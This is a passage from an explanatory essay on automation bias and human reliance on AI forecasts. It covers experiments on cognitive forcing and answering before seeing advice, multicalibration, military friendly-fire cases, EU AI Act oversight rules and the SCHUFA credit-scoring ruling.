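Suppose treatment is worthwhile when the chance of illness is above 50%. The best policy is to treat only the three groups in which 80 patients are ill, which gives the right decision for 480 of the 600 patients. But in the middle row, this means treating patients when the doctor is moderately confident that they are ill and not when the doctor is highly confident, which no sensible doctor would do. A doctor who assumes that more confidence, whether the doctor's own or the system's, makes illness more likely can get at most 420 decisions right. Relying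 on the system alone gets 360 right.

These numbers are contrived, but the proof needs only one pair of groups like the two in the middle row. Something similar could happen if a doctor was confident because of a striking shadow that the system had correctly judged harmless.

The remedy is to calibrate the system separately for each level of the doctor's confidence, a method called multicalibration. In the middle row, the system would then give a forecast of 80% when the doctor was moderately confident and 20% when the doctor was highly confident. A doctor could follow these numbers and get all 480 decisions right. But the system needs the doctor's confidence as an input, and its makers need many past cases in which doctors recorded their confidence.

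*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes an experiment with a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, and said how confident they were. They then saw an AI's calibrated probability that the card was red and could change their guess. In one group, the researchers chose the visible cards to make players' confidence clash with the AI's. When their first guess was not the best one, these players were at least 15 percentage points less likely to correct it than players in other groups.

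That comparison is not entirely fair, because the misleading cards also changed what players knew. In a better test, another group saw equally misleading cards, but the researchers had adjusted the AI's probabilities using the confidence of 302 earlier players. The adjustment led this group to make the best final guess about 2 percentage points more often, a small gain for the amount of data it took.

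### Estimating before seeing the forecast

Asking for the user's own estimate first is also meant to stop the system's number from becoming an anchor. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before they accept advice. In an online experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly for three-quarters of the meals.

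Some people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to choose an answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers call these three designs "cognitive forcing".

| | No AI | AI shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
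| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced over-reliance but did not detectably improve overall accuracy, and people using them still did much worse on the AI's mistakes than people who had no AI. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that when its suggestion was correct, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and about 67% of the time with cognitive forcing. On these rough numbers, cognitive forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. With a more accurate system, it would cause more mistakes than it prevented, because people would also follow less good advice.

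The three designs gave similar results, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a short wait. Some of the people who saw the suggestion at once also saw the AI's confidence when it was unsure, but this made no detectable difference. The forcing designs didn't clearly change how much people said they trusted the AI (3.72 out of 5, against 3.91). People who reported more trust did worse when the AI was wrong.

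Professionals showed a similar trade-off in *Who Goes First?*, by Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022). Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible problems in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI gave a confidence score for each problem and put a red flag beside any at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start, and the other eight saw it only after recording their own answers.

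People who answered first reported 65% of the problems the AI flagged, compared with 71% for the others. They agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rated it less useful. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 90% compared with 91%. The AI alone scored 94%, so most of the errors it could have prevented remained.

Answering first took no more time, perhaps because the radiologists made little use of the chance to revise their answers. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, equal to about 5% of the answers on which they had disagreed with the AI. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion.

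The experiment also suggests that a yes-or-no flag can distort how people use a probability. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the problems it rated at 55–59%, just below the threshold for a flag, and 48% of those it rated at 60–65%. Radiologists who answered before seeing the output reported 25% and 40%. Since they hardly changed their answers afterward, most of their 15-point rise must come from the images. The rise was 13 points larger in the first group, and the flag probably accounts for much of that difference. A designer who wants people to treat 59% and 61% alike should therefore leave out the flag.

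Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases from witness statements, with help from a fictitious AI that was wrong about the third. On that case, people who saw the AI's assessment before judging were less accurate than people who judged first. But the second group's judgments were recorded before they saw the assessment. The result therefore shows that seeing bad advice early does harm, but not that judging first helps people resist bad advice later.

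Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people to estimate, from 0 to 100, the chance that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. People were most accurate when they made one estimate before seeing an algorithm's and another afterward. But Fogliato and colleagues call the gain marginal, and an earlier experiment by Fogliato and others with a similar design found no difference.

These results may be weak partly because people defend an answer once they have given it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that each extra point of confidence in a first answer, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%, after allowing for which of the two was right. Someone with a 50% chance of switching would have a 37% chance if they were one point more confident. Only 27 people took part, and the researchers had not planned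 this analysis. Still, it suggests that asking people for their own answer first would be risky if they were as overconfident as the security officials in Friedman's study.

Reading the evidence first may reduce an AI's influence, even if people make no formal estimate of their own. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews swayed people most when the summaries came first. When people had already read reviews by other users, the summary often had no effect.

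Over-reliance may be worse at work than in many experiments, because the two differ in when people see the advice. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered before they saw the AI's advice. RisCanvi's users see its rating first and then confirm or change it, which Agudo and colleagues describe as the usual arrangement in government.

First estimates can be useful even if people revise them poorly. Once an organisation has enough of them, along with the system's forecasts and the outcomes, it can calculate how much weight to give the system's forecast and combine it with a person's first estimate by formula.

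### Training and accountability

Skitka and Mosier also tested training in the flight-simulator experiment that compared pairs of students with students working alone. Participants who were taught about automation bias and the errors it causes followed fewer of the computer's wrong prompts (commission errors) but missed just as many events when it gave no prompt (omission errors). This is probably because a prompt reminds trained people to check the gauges, but without one they have to keep watching on their own, which is the work the computer was supposed to save them.

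In another experiment, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students made fewer errors of both kinds if they expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In an earlier study, telling professional pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no difference. Pilots who felt accountable regardless of what they were told made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

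The improvements in these studies were in what people did, not just in how much trust they reported. But participants could check the computer against gauges, and people using a flood or election forecast have nothing as reliable to check it against. The closest substitute is information that the forecast left out.

Superiors also need to take more care in holding officials accountable when the advice is a probability. Judging each decision by its outcome adds to the fear of blame that already affects emergency managers. It would be fairer to ask what an official checked and whether the decision made sense at the stated probability.

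An organisation's default settings and training can also affect how much people rely on a system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the US Army runs its Patriot missile-defence system with how the Navy runs a similar one, AEGIS. Both systems can identify a threat and fire without human action. Army guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and critics said the Army's training relied on rote drills instead of judgment. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot units misidentified and shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, a person had to approve the engagement and did so.

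The Navy gave its sailors more responsibility. Several of them helped identify each aircraft, and a training manual warned that the identification equipment might fail. Yet in 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's AEGIS system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one.

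Kahn and colleagues sensibly conclude that organisations should match their policies and training to what a system can do, and review them when it changes. But two cases can't show which policy is safer. A fair comparison would need to count every time each service's crews followed or overruled their system, including the times that ended well. The cases do show that pushing people towards their own judgment can lead to disaster, as over-reliance can.

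### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in credit scoring, policing and justice, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency the Act calls "automation bias".

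The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of these systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Organisations should check the amended text to see whether the duty applies to them yet.

It is too early to know whether Article 14 will improve decisions, but awareness alone seems a weak remedy. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine in the simulator knew that a fire message was not enough evidence of a fire. The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces from cameras. With some exceptions, two people must verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Checking separately may matter, since Skitka's pairs worked together and made about as many errors as people working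 alone.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether calculating a probability can itself count as an automated decision (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will meet their payment obligations. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving such a score. EU data protection law generally prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, although it allows exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision.

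The court held that calculating the probability counts as an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the applicant could have lost the law's protection altogether, because the bank could have said that a person made the decision, and the agency, which knew how the score worked, could have denied making any decision.

The court did not say how much reliance counts as strong. Even if a bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score, its loan officers might have refused the same people based on their bank statements alone. To tell whether the score changed their decisions, someone would have to record the officers' estimates before they saw it. Strong reliance is also not necessarily over-reliance, since an accurate score may deserve that much weight. The ruling protects people's right to challenge a decision, whether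 or not the score behind it is accurate.

Critics object that human overseers can't do the checking these laws assume. Green argued in a 2022 paper that people are generally bad at catching an algorithm's mistakes, and that requiring oversight can make a flawed system look safe while shifting the blame to whoever is nominally in charge. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out that errors also become harder to detect as AI becomes more capable. If a system makes a serious error in one of every 200 cases and an overseer reviews 20 cases a day, the overseer will encounter one about every two working weeks.

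The objection is even stronger for probabilities, because an overseer who reviews cases one at a time cannot check calibration at all.

The best reply is that overseers are useful in other ways. They can notice facts the system didn't have, as the child-protection screeners in Allegheny County apparently did when a fault produced wrong scores. They can also hear appeals and give reasons for a decision, which can't be done with a probability alone. Checking the numbers should be left to someone who has a record of many forecasts and their outcomes. Green proposes that government agencies should have to show that their planned oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. An agency could test this by putting wrong scores into practice cases, then counting how many its staff catch and how many correct scores they overrule.
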